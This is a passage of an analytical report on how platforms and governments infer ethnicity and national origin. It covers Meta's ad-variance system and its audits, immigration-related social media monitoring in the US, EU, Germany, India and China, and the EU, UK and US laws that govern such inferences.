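Errors in BISG could make skewed ad delivery look even. Suppose an audience is 20% Black, and BISG labels half of the Black users White because they live in richer areas, so the measured audience is 10% Black. If the ad reaches the Black users in poorer areas at the normal rate and those in richer areas not at all, 10% of its views will go to users labelled Black. The measured variance will be zero, although the true Black share of views is only half the Black share of the audience.

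Meta counts a user as a member of a group if BISG gives that group a probability of at least 50%, so its counts have the same problems as assigning each person to their most likely group. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) uses simulated ads to show that audits can miss skewed ad delivery if they ignore inference errors, and recommends that systems such as VRS correct for these errors.

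### What outside audits found

In Meta's own two-week trial, the proportion of housing ads with a variance by race above 10% fell by 54% under the better version of VRS. The settlement also required an outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and paid. The Justice Department's web page on the case lists five Guidehouse reports up to December 2024. Guidehouse ran no ads itself and recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied, so it could check Meta's arithmetic but not the data.

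Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test, running each ad both with and without VRS. The system is mandatory only for housing ads, so they switched it on by declaring the ads as housing. VRS brought the variance by race below 10% in all 18 tests, and below 5% in 15 of them. The test is slightly circular because the researchers estimated the eligible share by averaging the VRS ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target. But the uploaded voters who matched an account were 43% Black, close to the 42% estimated from the ads, so the result probably holds.

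VRS changed the audience much less for job and credit ads, where it is voluntary. The hair product ad's viewers were 60% to 65% Black without VRS, 43% to 44% when the researchers declared it as a housing ad, and 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad. This comparison used only one ad, but it is the most worrying result in the study, because unequal access to job ads does as much harm as unequal access to housing ads.

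Evening out delivery with VRS also meant that ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, at a 12% higher cost per person. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both groups being compared saw it less often than without VRS, which the researchers call levelling down. When they instead split the budget between separate campaigns for each group, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost. The extra expense therefore seems to come from Meta's design and not from fairness itself.

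The settlement's targets also left gaps:

- The variance counts views, not people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as perfectly even.
- Every ad counts equally, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% had 79% of the views. Meta could have met the 81% target while leaving those ads uncorrected, though there is no evidence that it did.
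- The complaint alleged discrimination by national origin, but VRS covers only race and gender, as Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, points out for the research group Upturn. Because BISG counts most Arab Americans as White, an apartment ad that never reached Nadia Khoury or anyone like her could still pass.

It is unclear whether VRS is still running in December 2026. The Justice Department said in 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026, and a court letter from that time, on Docket Alarm, gives the same planned end date for the settlement. Corpus and Koenecke, writing shortly before that date, describe the system as in operation. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' web pages, shows that Meta's help page still had advertisers choose a special ad category in late August. An ad enters VRS when the advertiser declares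 a category, but Meta could keep the categories for its targeting restrictions and switch off the bid changes. An outsider could find out by repeating the paired test, at $20 an ad.

### LinkedIn's estimates

LinkedIn uses inferred ethnicity to measure bias in its systems, and has gone further than Meta to avoid labelling anyone. Its method combines BISG with survey responses from a small set of members who stated their own ethnicity. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes the original design, and *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest account.

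For each test, the software recalculates the probabilities, encrypts them immediately and never stores them on disk. Two parties then carry out the calculation together, and neither can link a member to both an ethnicity estimate and a test result. They use a form of encryption that lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. Suppose LinkedIn wants to know how many Black members saw a job post, and three members who saw it have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.9 of being Black. The computer adds the three encrypted numbers, and only the total, 1.8, is decrypted, with noise added so that nobody can learn about an individual by comparing several tests.

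LinkedIn has used the method to test whether its systems are fair to the people they rank and to the people who view the results. Adding up probabilities should give better totals than Meta's 50% rule, but it can shrink real gaps between groups, as it did with party registration in Florida and North Carolina. A LinkedIn test that finds no gap is therefore weaker evidence than one that finds a gap. LinkedIn's staff wrote the 2026 account, so it is not an independent check.

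### Could platforms simply ask?

Platforms that infer ethnicity for audits argue that they can't measure discrimination otherwise. The audits of Meta show that measuring discrimination requires data on ethnicity, but that inference is only one way of getting it. Meta's ads were skewed after it had deleted the affinity labels, and nobody could have shown that without knowing the race of the viewers. Imana and colleagues used what voters had reported about themselves and never inferred anyone's ethnicity from a name.

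A platform could survey its users about their ethnicity instead of inferring it. Suppose 10,000 people in a random sample answer, and 1,000 of them are Black. If about half of all users saw a job ad last month, the platform could measure the gap between the shares of Black users and other users who saw it to within about 3.3 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to detect the kind of skew that Imana and colleagues found, and would require answers from only a tiny fraction of a large platform's users.

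VRS corrects individual ads, and a survey is much less useful for that. If 1% of users have stated their ethnicity, an ad that reaches 1,000 people will reach about ten who have, and perhaps one of those will be Black. BISG gives an estimate for every viewer whose surname and zip code are known. The argument for inference is therefore strong when a platform has to adjust each ad while it runs, but weak when it only wants to know whether its system discriminates overall.

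Asking users for their ethnicity also has problems. People who answer may differ from those who don't, and only 14% of the authors whom Lockhart and colleagues emailed took their survey. Answers also create a permanent record of users' ethnicity unless the platform protects them, whereas LinkedIn discards its estimates after each test. But inference misses people too. Google sorts users into male, female and unknown for its advertisers, and Corpus and Koenecke note that the unknown users are more likely to be poor, because poorer people tend to leave fewer traces online. They also object that inferred labels take away users' control over how a platform classifies them. Users can decline to answer a survey question but have no such choice with BISG.

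A version of LinkedIn's arrangement seems the most defensible. A platform would ask a sample of users their race or ethnicity, use the answers to measure how often BISG is wrong about each group, and correct its estimates for everyone else. The sample would have to be large enough to reveal errors that vary within a group, such as those for Black users in richer areas. This would not work for national origin, because BISG does not estimate it. A platform that wanted to know whether Lebanese Americans were seeing its housing ads would have to ask them, or use a method that recognises Lebanese names.

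## Government use in immigration control and censorship

A government can use social media to monitor posts, link an account to a known person, or infer that person's ethnicity or origin. News reports often call all three surveillance, but the evidence for each is very different. The table shows what is publicly known about each case in this section. The Chinese case concerns a company that has to enforce state censorship.

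| Case | Monitors posts | Links accounts to people | Infers ethnicity or origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| US border agency, Babel X | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| US visa and residence checks | Yes | Applicants list their own accounts | Not shown |
| ICE, Zignal licence | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |
| ICE, threat monitoring contract | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| EU asylum agency, until 2019 | Yes | No | Not shown, but it chose what to read by language |
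| German asylum office | No, it reads phones | The applicant is present | Yes |
| Maharashtra, India | No, it uses speech | The speaker is present | Yes, in development |
| Douyin, China | Yes | Not needed | Requested but not built |

### Screening travellers and visa holders

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) has used a commercial search tool called Babel X since at least 2019, according to Amnesty International (2025). An officer enters one identifier, such as a name, email address or phone number, and the tool gathers the person's posts, IP addresses, employment history and phone advertising ID, which can show where the phone has been. It can keep searching for new material, and it scores posts for sentiment and likely intent.

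CBP describes Babel X as a way to compile information on "travellers who may be subject to further screening". One of its privacy documents shows that it has used the tool on refugees and asylum seekers. CBP therefore monitors posts and links them to people, but it selects those people by their legal status, which it already knows. The most likely mistake is linking posts to the wrong person. For example, an officer who started from a name alone could read the posts of another person with the same name.

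Amnesty objects that software that guesses intent makes many errors and could treat support for Palestinians as antisemitism. It also sees a high risk that the government uses Babel X in "Catch and Revoke", a State Department programme that cancels the visas of foreigners over their views. This assessment is weaker than evidence of use, and Babel Street, which makes the tool, did not answer Amnesty's questions.

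Applicants for visas and residence permits have to list their social media accounts, so the government doesn't need software to find the accounts. In March 2025 the State Department told consulates to refer certain student and exchange visitor applicants for a mandatory social media check. It extended the checks to all student and exchange visitor applicants in June, and to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas and their families in December. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which decides on work permits, green cards and citizenship, completed 12,502 individual checks in the 2025 fiscal year.

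If Nadia applied for an H-1B visa, an officer would check her posts because of the type of visa. Her application would already state that she is a Canadian citizen born in Kuwait, so the officer would be reading the posts for her opinions.

The government says its aim is security. In *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, Clayton and Jude (2026) cite a presidential order that seeks to protect Americans from foreigners who plan attacks or "espouse hateful ideology". They add that consular officers may not revoke a visa on mere suspicion, and that posts only "may open lines of inquiry" about an applicant.

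Three labour unions, led by the United Auto Workers (UAW), sued in October 2025. UAW's *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security use AI to search the posts of visa holders and permanent residents for views the government dislikes. It also describes March 2026 guidance that tells USCIS officers to count antisemitic or anti-American activity heavily against green card applicants. One example in the guidance is a post of a map with "Israel" crossed out and "Palestine" written in its place.

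The government argued that the unions had no standing to sue, because they described anonymous members and survey results instead of anyone facing an imminent threat. On 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein let the case proceed, according to EFF (2026), the digital rights group that represents the unions. A court assumes at this stage that plausible allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that the programme exists as the unions describe it. The complaint is about selecting people by opinion and immigration status, and does not rest on software that guesses ethnicity.

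### ICE's monitoring contracts

Babel X can start from a person and find their posts. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, also wants to identify people from their posts, and it buys tools to do this.

In September 2025 ICE bought a five-year, $5.7 million licence for Zignal, a social media monitoring platform, according to Jacobin's *ICE Will Use AI to Surveil Social Media* (2025). Zignal's maker claims to analyse more than 8 billion posts a day in over 100 languages and sort them into "curated detection feeds", according to Reader Supported News' *ICE Is Building a Social Media Panopticon*. A procurement forecast on HigherGov, a site that tracks federal contracts, describes the purpose as filling "operational gaps" in ICE's investigations branch. These sources don't show which feeds ICE set up or whether any feed has led to an arrest.

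ICE also asked companies how they would run a round-the-clock monitoring programme, according to Techdirt's *How ICE's Plan To Monitor Social Media Threatens Not Just Privacy* (2025). This was a request for information, which agencies use to survey the market without committing to anything. ICE's reason was that earlier approaches had "limited success", as quoted in NextShark's *ICE plans round-the-clock social media surveillance of immigrants, activists*.

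ICE did go ahead with a separate contract to monitor social media. YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026) follows up an investigation that the Christian Science Monitor and the University of California, Berkeley published on 1 December 2026. In a work statement from May 2025, ICE asked for real-time monitoring of nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and LinkedIn. The contractor was to rate posts about ICE as positive, neutral or negative, track users' emotions and topics over time, and send ICE a daily summary of negative references to the agency. Amivero, a Virginia company, won the order in September 2025. The order is worth up to $8.19 million over three years and pays for about 15 full-time staff.

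If fifteen people each worked 40 hours a week and covered every hour of the week, three or four would be on duty at a time. They can read only a tiny fraction of what people post on nine platforms, so whose posts a human sees depends on the search terms and the software's rankings.

In an undated tender for the same kind of service, ICE asks for the ability to connect a user's accounts on different platforms, locate the user more precisely than location tags allow, and search the internet for a face from a photograph. Once the contractor has identified a threat, it has to supply the person's legal name, date of birth, Social Security number, addresses, employer, vehicle registration and criminal record, where available. If it can't fully identify the person, it should supply clues such as a possible city, university, relatives or associates. Ethnicity and nationality are not among the listed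 details or clues.

Under the tender, contractors may look only at public material and may not get around access restrictions or interact with the people they watch.

#### Threats and criticism

ICE says in the tender that threats against its staff began online and spread to attacks on its buildings and employees' homes. DHS says death threats against officers have risen by 8,000% since President Trump returned to office, but declined to give the number of threats. The same percentage could describe a rise from 1 threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. DHS denies conducting mass surveillance.

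Protecting staff from violence is a legitimate reason to look for threats, but it doesn't explain why ICE wants a daily count of "negative references" as well as threats. Mary Ellen Callahan, a former DHS chief privacy officer, told the Christian Science Monitor that the arrangement "chills First Amendment-protected speech". According to ICE's privacy assessment from August 2025, its tools search for threat-based keywords, which would be much narrower than what the work statement describes. The two documents are hard to reconcile, and outsiders can't see which one the contractor follows.

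When public information doesn't reveal who owns an account, the government can demand the name from the platform. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has sued on behalf of four anonymous users to block such demands. It says DHS has sent hundreds of administrative subpoenas to technology companies over the past year and that, after companies and users objected, prosecutors switched to more secretive grand jury subpoenas. One of the four had written "Burn ICE to the ground" after a shooting, and another had sworn at DHS, ICE and the president. ABC News' *ACLU seeks court order blocking Trump administration's efforts to unmask ICE critics* (2026) reports that the government has until 14 December to reply and that a judge will hear arguments on 6 January. DHS has said its subpoenas arose from investigations into threats and the publication of officers' personal details.

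### Selecting people without a classifier

None of these contracts, privacy documents and court papers shows a US immigration agency using software to infer ethnicity or national origin from social media. The closest example in the records is a camera-based project from May 2025, when DHS hired four companies to develop software that would catalogue the physical characteristics of passengers approaching airport checkpoints, according to hacked DHS files summarized in a timeline by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. It is unclear from the summary whether ethnicity is one of the characteristics, and a development contract isn't evidence that the software works or is in use.

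The agencies probably have little need for such a classifier. Once they have linked an account to a name, government files are a far better source for the person's birthplace and citizenship than their posts. *Understanding ICE Surveillance and its Civil Rights Implications* (Gibbons-Shapiro, 2026) describes software from the company Palantir that combines data from several agencies, including tax and health insurance records, into one profile per person. The classifier's guesses would be most useful for people who appear in no file, but nobody could check those guesses.

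Monitoring can still fall mainly on certain ethnic groups, most simply through language. Suppose ICE watched 9,000 accounts that post in English and 1,000 that post in Arabic, all of them harmless. If its keywords wrongly flagged 2% of the English accounts and 8% of the Arabic ones, it would flag 180 English accounts and 80 Arabic ones. Arabic speakers would be 10% of the accounts but 31% of the flags. Such a gap is plausible because the Arabic word *shahid*, which translators usually render as "martyr", is also a common way to refer to someone who has been killed. ICE's tender requires contractors to translate threats they find in foreign languages, so such posts are within its scope.

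Searching a suspect's network has a similar effect. The tender calls for "link analysis" that connects one suspect to others, and for information on possible relatives and associates. In the earlier example of guessing from friends, Arab Americans made up 10% of a platform's users but half of Arab American users' friends. An analyst who checked all the friends of one Arab American user would therefore, on average, pick Arab Americans at five times their share of the platform. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, describes how ICE used social media to track the Vermont farm workers' group Migrant Justice, find members to arrest and compile files on their social circles.

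An agency can also select people by origin when it decides which applicants to check, before anyone reads a post. The Brennan Center says an earlier plan for monitoring visa holders took its criteria from the first Trump administration's ban on travel from several mainly Muslim countries, and would probably have affected the same people. In 2025 two students in California alleged in a lawsuit that the government had cancelled students' visas because of their African, Arab, Asian, Middle Eastern or Muslim backgrounds. Amnesty, which reports the case, says many of the students who lost visas had never protested, and some had had only minor contact with the police, such as a traffic ticket. This is consistent with selection from police records and isn't evidence that software guessed anyone's background from posts.

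### The EU asylum agency's reports

From 2017 the European Asylum Support Office, now the EU Agency for Asylum, read social media posts in languages common among migrants, such as Arabic, Dari and Tigrinya. It sent regular reports to EU governments on migration routes, smugglers' offers and what people were saying about asylum. The agency wanted early warning of sudden changes of route, which can overwhelm reception centres. Its staff described trends and did not compile files on individuals.

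In November 2019 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, temporarily banned the European Asylum Support Office's social media monitoring reports. It found that the agency had no adequate legal basis for the monitoring. It also warned that people who know they are being watched may censor themselves, and that the reports could harm groups as well as individuals.

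This kind of monitoring can harm members of a group without naming any of them, so the usual defence that it names nobody is inadequate. Suppose a report says that many Eritreans on a certain forum are discussing a route through one border town, and the police there start stopping everyone who looks Eritrean. Eritreans who have never used the forum are now worse off, although there is no record about them to correct or delete. The agency also didn't need an ethnicity classifier, because people who post in Tigrinya are mostly Eritreans and people from northern Ethiopia.

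### Germany's checks on names, dialects and phones

Germany is the clearest case of a government that uses software to infer origin, but it tests asylum seekers in person and does not search their public posts. The Federal Office for Migration and Refugees introduced three tools in 2017 for applicants who arrive without a passport:

- **Names.** The applicant types their name in Arabic script. The program converts it to the Latin alphabet by a single standard and indicates where the name is common.
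- **Dialect.** The applicant describes a picture aloud for a couple of minutes. The program returns a probability for each language or Arabic dialect.
- **Phones.** The program extracts data from the applicant's phone and summarises the country codes of contacts and calls, the languages of messages, the country endings of websites visited, and location data. It can also show usernames for services such as Facebook.

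Governments have a legitimate reason to check where asylum seekers come from. In 2017 investigators found that a German army officer, Franco A., had obtained protection by posing as a Syrian refugee, even though he had given his interview in French. A dialect test would probably have shown that he was not Syrian.

The office put the dialect program's error rate at about 15% in 2018. If 5% of applicants were lying and the program misjudged 15% of both liars and honest applicants, more than three-quarters of the mismatches it reported would involve honest applicants. Speech recognition has improved greatly since 2018.

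A better program would still face the problem that dialects don't follow borders. Levantine Arabic is the everyday language of Syria, Lebanon, Jordan and the Palestinian territories. If Nadia spoke it, the correct answer would be "Levantine", which fits her family but doesn't show where she was born or what citizenship she holds.

*Invading Refugees' Phones* (2020), by Anna Biselli and Lea Beckmann for the German legal group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), reports that the name program worked for 85% to 90% of applicants from countries such as Syria and Iraq but for only about 35% of those from north-west Africa, where people often spell their names in the French way. These figures measure how well the program converted names to the Latin alphabet, and its accuracy on origin could be lower. About 2% of the phone reports that the office evaluated contradicted what the applicant had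 said, and most were of no use. The office can argue that the tools also help applicants who have no papers by confirming true accounts. But it searched many phones to find a few contradictions, and a contradiction doesn't prove that the applicant lied, since a Syrian who spent three years in Turkey will probably have many Turkish contacts.

In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled, in the case of an Afghan woman whom GFF supported, that the office may not routinely read phones. It must first consider less intrusive ways of establishing identity, such as checking other documents or questioning the applicant.

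### Bengali speakers in Maharashtra

In January 2026 Devendra Fadnavis, chief minister of the Indian state of Maharashtra, announced that the state was developing an AI tool with the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay to identify Bangladeshis living there illegally. The tool analyses how a person speaks and does not use social media posts. Fadnavis said it was about 60% successful. The state argues that undocumented migrants may hold forged Indian papers, so the police need a way to decide whose documents to examine closely.

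A 60% success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the developers tested the tool. If the tool had to label equal numbers of Indians and Bangladeshis as one or the other, random guessing would score 50%. The base-rate problem would apply here too, since most Bengali speakers the police stopped in Mumbai could well be Indian citizens.

The linguistic objection would hold even if the tool recognised dialects perfectly, because a dialect can at best show where a person's way of speaking comes from, and the police want to know the person's citizenship. Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh and of the Indian states of West Bengal and Tripura, and India's 2011 census counted about 97 million speakers. Dialects change gradually across the border. Sylheti, for example, is spoken both in north-eastern Bangladesh and in the Indian state of Assam. Many Hindu families moved from what is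 now Bangladesh to India after the partition of 1947, and their grandchildren may still have an eastern accent.

Errors can do serious harm. Human Rights Watch reported in July 2025 that India had expelled hundreds of Bengali-speaking Muslims to Bangladesh without due process, and that some of them were Indian citizens. Those expulsions happened before the tool existed, so officials were already treating language as a sign of nationality. Software could make this practice faster and make it seem precise. Using the tool only to decide whose papers to check would limit the harm, provided the police accept genuine papers.

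### Uyghur and Cantonese on Douyin

ByteDance makes TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin. In 2021 a former employee who had worked on the company's moderation technology told the news site Protocol that Douyin moderators had repeatedly asked for a program that would detect Uyghur speech in livestreams and cut off those streams automatically. Uyghur is the language of a mostly Muslim people in north-western China. According to the employee, ByteDance decided not to build the program because it had too little Uyghur data and staff were already watching the most popular streams closely.

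The moderators' reason was that they couldn't understand Uyghur and feared being blamed if they missed something the authorities regarded as separatism or terrorism. Such a detector would have been far more precise at inferring ethnicity than the one in Maharashtra, because few people other than Uyghurs speak the language, but it would have missed Uyghurs who streamed in Mandarin.

Speakers of other languages had similar trouble. The former employee said that when moderators couldn't understand a language or dialect, they warned the speakers to switch to Mandarin and cut off those who didn't, whatever the topic. Cantonese speakers in southern China have also complained that Douyin interrupted their streams, in some cases with a notice that the app could not recognise their language. Cantonese has tens of millions of speakers, so a lack of moderators is a weak excuse for a company of ByteDance's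 size, which could have hired Cantonese speakers and applied the same censorship rules to everyone.

This evidence comes mainly from one anonymous account and users' complaints, and it describes ByteDance as it was several years ago. If the account is right, the company never had a Uyghur detector, but moderators could still cut off a Uyghur who sang or sold fruit on a livestream in their own language, just because the moderators didn't understand it.

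## What the law says about inferred ethnicity

In the EU and the UK, a guess that Nadia Khoury is Arab gets the same legal protection as her own statement that she is. US federal law mostly regulates how people use such a guess, although some states now treat the guess itself as sensitive data. Guesses about citizenship, birthplace or migrant status get less consistent protection in all three jurisdictions.

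### Data that reveal ethnicity indirectly

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. In both versions, Article 9 bans processing personal data "revealing racial or ethnic origin", one of the special categories, unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Storing, sorting and publishing data all count as processing. The article's wording left open whether the ban covers ethnic origin that a reader or a program has to infer.

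In 2022 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled, in case C-184/20, that personal data counts as special category data if it indirectly reveals sensitive information. Lithuania required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, including their partners' names, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. A partner's name isn't sensitive in itself, but it can show that someone is gay, so the Court treated publishing it as processing special category data. The same reasoning applies to data that reveals ethnic origin, which is also a special category.

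The Court's reasoning applies even more strongly to ethnicity. Article 9 covers data "revealing" ethnic origin but data "concerning" sexual orientation, and the Court's adviser had said that "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. The Court refused to draw that distinction because it would weaken the protection. Even if the Court had drawn it, inferred ethnicity would still have been protected.

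Later rulings applied the principle to social networks and to uncertain guesses. In *CJEU Case C-252/21*, its 2023 ruling on a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority, the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 9 applies when processing allows sensitive information to be revealed about the user or anyone else. It therefore protects Nadia's relatives in Europe if a program uses her profile to label them. According to Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt*, neither the purpose of the processing nor the accuracy of the data matters. In its 2024 Lindenapotheke ruling, the Court treated orders from an online pharmacy as health data even though the customer might be buying for someone else. By the same reasoning, both a 77% probability that a user is Arab and a wrong label are special category data.

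Read literally, these rulings could turn almost any customer list into special category data, since software can guess ethnicity from many surnames. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's regulator, avoids this by looking at what an organisation does with the names. According to the ICO's *What is special category data?*, a company does not need an Article 9 exception just to hold names or photos on a customer database. Article 9 applies once the company intends to infer ethnicity from them, or to treat someone differently because of such an inference, "regardless of how confident" it is in the inference. Until April 2024, the guidance treated certainty as a factor.

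The British test is more practical, but it may not cover cases where nobody intends to infer ethnicity. The ad delivery systems described earlier, for example, can learn from clicks to show an ad disproportionately to Black users. A British court could find that Article 9 doesn't apply to such a system, while the EU's broader wording might cover it. Any protection in Britain would then have to come from discrimination law.

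The ICO has applied the rule to ethnicity inferred from names. In 2020 it found that the Conservative Party had bought estimates of the ethnic origin of about 10 million voters, based on their first names and surnames. The party deleted the estimates, and in 2021 the head of the ICO told members of parliament that the party had had no legal basis for collecting them.

Article 9 allows such inference for research and statistics if EU or national law provides for it and protects the people concerned. The health researcher who wants to count the Arab Americans in a sample would therefore have a much better case than the party did, at least if the study reported only totals.

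### Nationality and country of birth

Article 9 does not list nationality, country of birth or immigration status. Whether it covers them depends on what "ethnic origin" means, which the Court has addressed in discrimination cases.

Ismar Huskic was born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, moved to Denmark in 1993 and became a Danish citizen in 2000. When he and his Danish-born partner applied for a car loan, the lender asked only him for a copy of a passport or residence permit, because his driving licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and its free-trade partners. Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded him compensation, and a district court upheld the award.

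In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU found that a lender's rule for people born outside a list of countries did not discriminate, directly or indirectly, by ethnic origin. The Court said that ethnicity rests on several factors, such as shared nationality, religion, language and cultural background, so birthplace alone can't establish it. A country may also contain many ethnic groups. Since the rule applied to everyone born outside the listed countries, it did not single out any particular group.

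That last step is the weakest part of the ruling. Huskic's side had argued that people of Danish ethnicity would always be treated better, and it is hard to see why a rule should be less suspect because it burdens more minorities.

The Court has since moved some way towards that view, in a case about Danish public housing. Denmark reduces the stock of public family housing in certain poor areas where more than half of the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants", a group that would include Huskic. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), nationality or country of birth is still not enough on its own to establish ethnic origin. But a criterion that covers several ethnic origins can be directly linked to ethnicity, and the disadvantage need not fall on only one group. The Court left it to the Danish judges to decide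 whether the housing law discriminates.

Both rulings interpret the EU's Race Equality Directive, which expressly excludes differences of treatment based on nationality. The GDPR doesn't define ethnic origin, so a judge applying Article 9 would probably start from the factors in those rulings. On that basis, a record that Nadia was born in Kuwait would not be special category data by itself.

A country inferred from social media data arguably deserves more protection than the same country copied from a passport. If a program infers "Lebanon" from Nadia's surname, her Arabic posts and her friends' profiles, it has relied on language and cultural background, which are among the criteria the Court uses to define ethnicity.

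### The proposal to amend the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, including the GDPR. A leaked draft would have reversed the Court's position on inferred data. IAPP's *European Commission proposes significant reforms to GDPR, AI Act* quotes a lawyer's summary that data would be special category data only if it "directly revealed" a trait. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that traits deduced through profiling or cross-referencing would no longer have qualified automatically. A classifier's label identifying Nadia as Arab could therefore have lost its protection, even though a post in which she wrote "I'm Arab" would have kept it.

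The Commission dropped the change to the scope of sensitive data from its proposed GDPR amendments before publishing them. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The published version instead adds exceptions to Article 9, including one for developing and operating AI. According to a February 2026 note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, a company could use this exception only if it does not aim to process special category data but some remains in its data anyway. This would exclude a firm that sets out to label people's ethnicity, but probably not the developer of an LLM trained on millions of posts. The finished model might then infer people's ethnicity at any user's request.

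The campaign group EDRi (2026) objects that the changes would weaken protection for both explicit and inferred sensitive data. That is a fair criticism of the exception for developers, but anyone who uses the model to label people would still need their own exception. The change would therefore do more to legalise the tool than its use for profiling.

None of this is law yet in December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. That position keeps the existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow, and adds safeguards for using sensitive data in AI training (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February, and the three institutions can start negotiating only after that (Rudl,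 *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy (noyb, *Ranking*, 2026), so a narrower definition of sensitive data could still come back.

### EU rules on adverts and AI

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses special category data. Unlike Article 9, the ban has no exception for consent. Targeting adverts with Facebook's old "multicultural affinity" labels would almost certainly break the ban, even though many of the labels were wrong.

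Proxies for sensitive traits are harder to judge. In 2024 LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers target European users by the groups they had joined, after campaigners complained that membership could reveal such traits. The Digital Services Act takes its list of sensitive traits from Article 9 of the GDPR, which does not include nationality. An advert targeted at people who used to live in Lebanon might therefore be lawful where one targeted at Arabs would not be.

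The AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to sort individuals by race and certain other traits. Biometric data comes from the technical processing of a person's body or behaviour, such as when software measures a face. The ban doesn't cover inferences from a name, a post or a list of friends, because these are not biometric data. Under the Act, it is generally illegal to run DeepFace on someone's profile photo to label their race, but not to ask an LLM to guess it from their name.

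The ban depends more on the type of data than on the harm. Lawmakers had some reason to single out faces, which people can't change and can hardly avoid showing in public. But surnames are also hard to change, and software can guess ethnicity from them about as accurately as from faces, as far as such different tests can be compared. The ban exempts some police uses and the labelling of lawfully acquired sets of images, for example to check that they include enough faces from each group.

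The Act allows AI in immigration control but classes much of it as high-risk. The high-risk systems include those that authorities use to assess the risk a traveller poses, to help decide asylum, visa or residence applications, or to identify people during migration control. Providers must manage risks, test their data and keep records, and a human must be able to oversee the system. These duties do not apply yet. Once they do, they should cover Germany's dialect program, which helps decide asylum claims. Software that summarised Tigrinya posts to forecast migration routes would probably not be covered, because it does not assess individuals.

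### United States: discrimination law

No U.S. federal law stops a company from guessing a person's ethnicity or national origin. The Fair Housing Act, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act ban discrimination by race or national origin in housing, jobs and credit, whether the decision rests on a stated fact or a guess. A landlord who guesses from an applicant's surname that she is Lebanese may not turn her away for that reason. In some cases the law even encourages inference. Federal rules generally stop lenders from asking borrowers their race, except for mortgages and a few other purposes, so regulators have tested car loans for bias using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surname and address.

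Discrimination through proxies is harder to prove, because an advertiser who chose an interest such as The Shade Room may never have written down a reason. Plaintiffs can instead argue disparate impact, meaning that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than others without good justification. The Justice Department used that argument, among others, in the housing case that Meta settled. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases the lowest priority, but private plaintiffs can still bring them under the housing and employment statutes, where the Supreme Court has accepted the argument.

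American law also has a gap in its protection against citizenship discrimination. In *Espinoza v. Farah* (1973), a Texas factory had refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a lawful resident, because she was a Mexican citizen. The Supreme Court held that this was not discrimination by national origin, and noted that nearly all the factory's workers in San Antonio were of Mexican descent. A 1986 law protects some groups from citizenship discrimination in hiring, but not people on temporary visas like Nadia's. Birthplace does count as national origin, so Huskic might have done better in an American court.

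### State privacy laws and the TikTok notice

About twenty US states have general privacy laws, and most treat data revealing racial or ethnic origin, or citizenship or immigration status, as sensitive. Colorado's regulations name "sensitive data inferences" and generally require consent for them. Maryland bans the sale of sensitive data, which it defines to include national origin. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of their sensitive data, but only if the business collects the data to infer characteristics about people, a condition close to the ICO's test.

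The table shows which guesses about Nadia each law would protect if it applied to her.

| Guess | GDPR, Article 9 | Title VII (US jobs) | California privacy law | Maryland privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arab | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lebanese family | Arguably | Yes | Arguably | Yes |
| Born in Kuwait | Not on its own | Yes | Not listed | Probably |
| Canadian citizen | Not on its own | No | Yes | Yes |
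| On a temporary visa | No | No | Yes | Yes |

These laws also alarmed TikTok users in January 2026, when the app's American business passed to a new joint venture and users had to accept an updated privacy notice. The notice listed ethnic origin, national origin and immigration status among the information TikTok could collect. At a time of mass immigration arrests, many users took this to mean that the app would work out who was an immigrant, and some said they would delete it.

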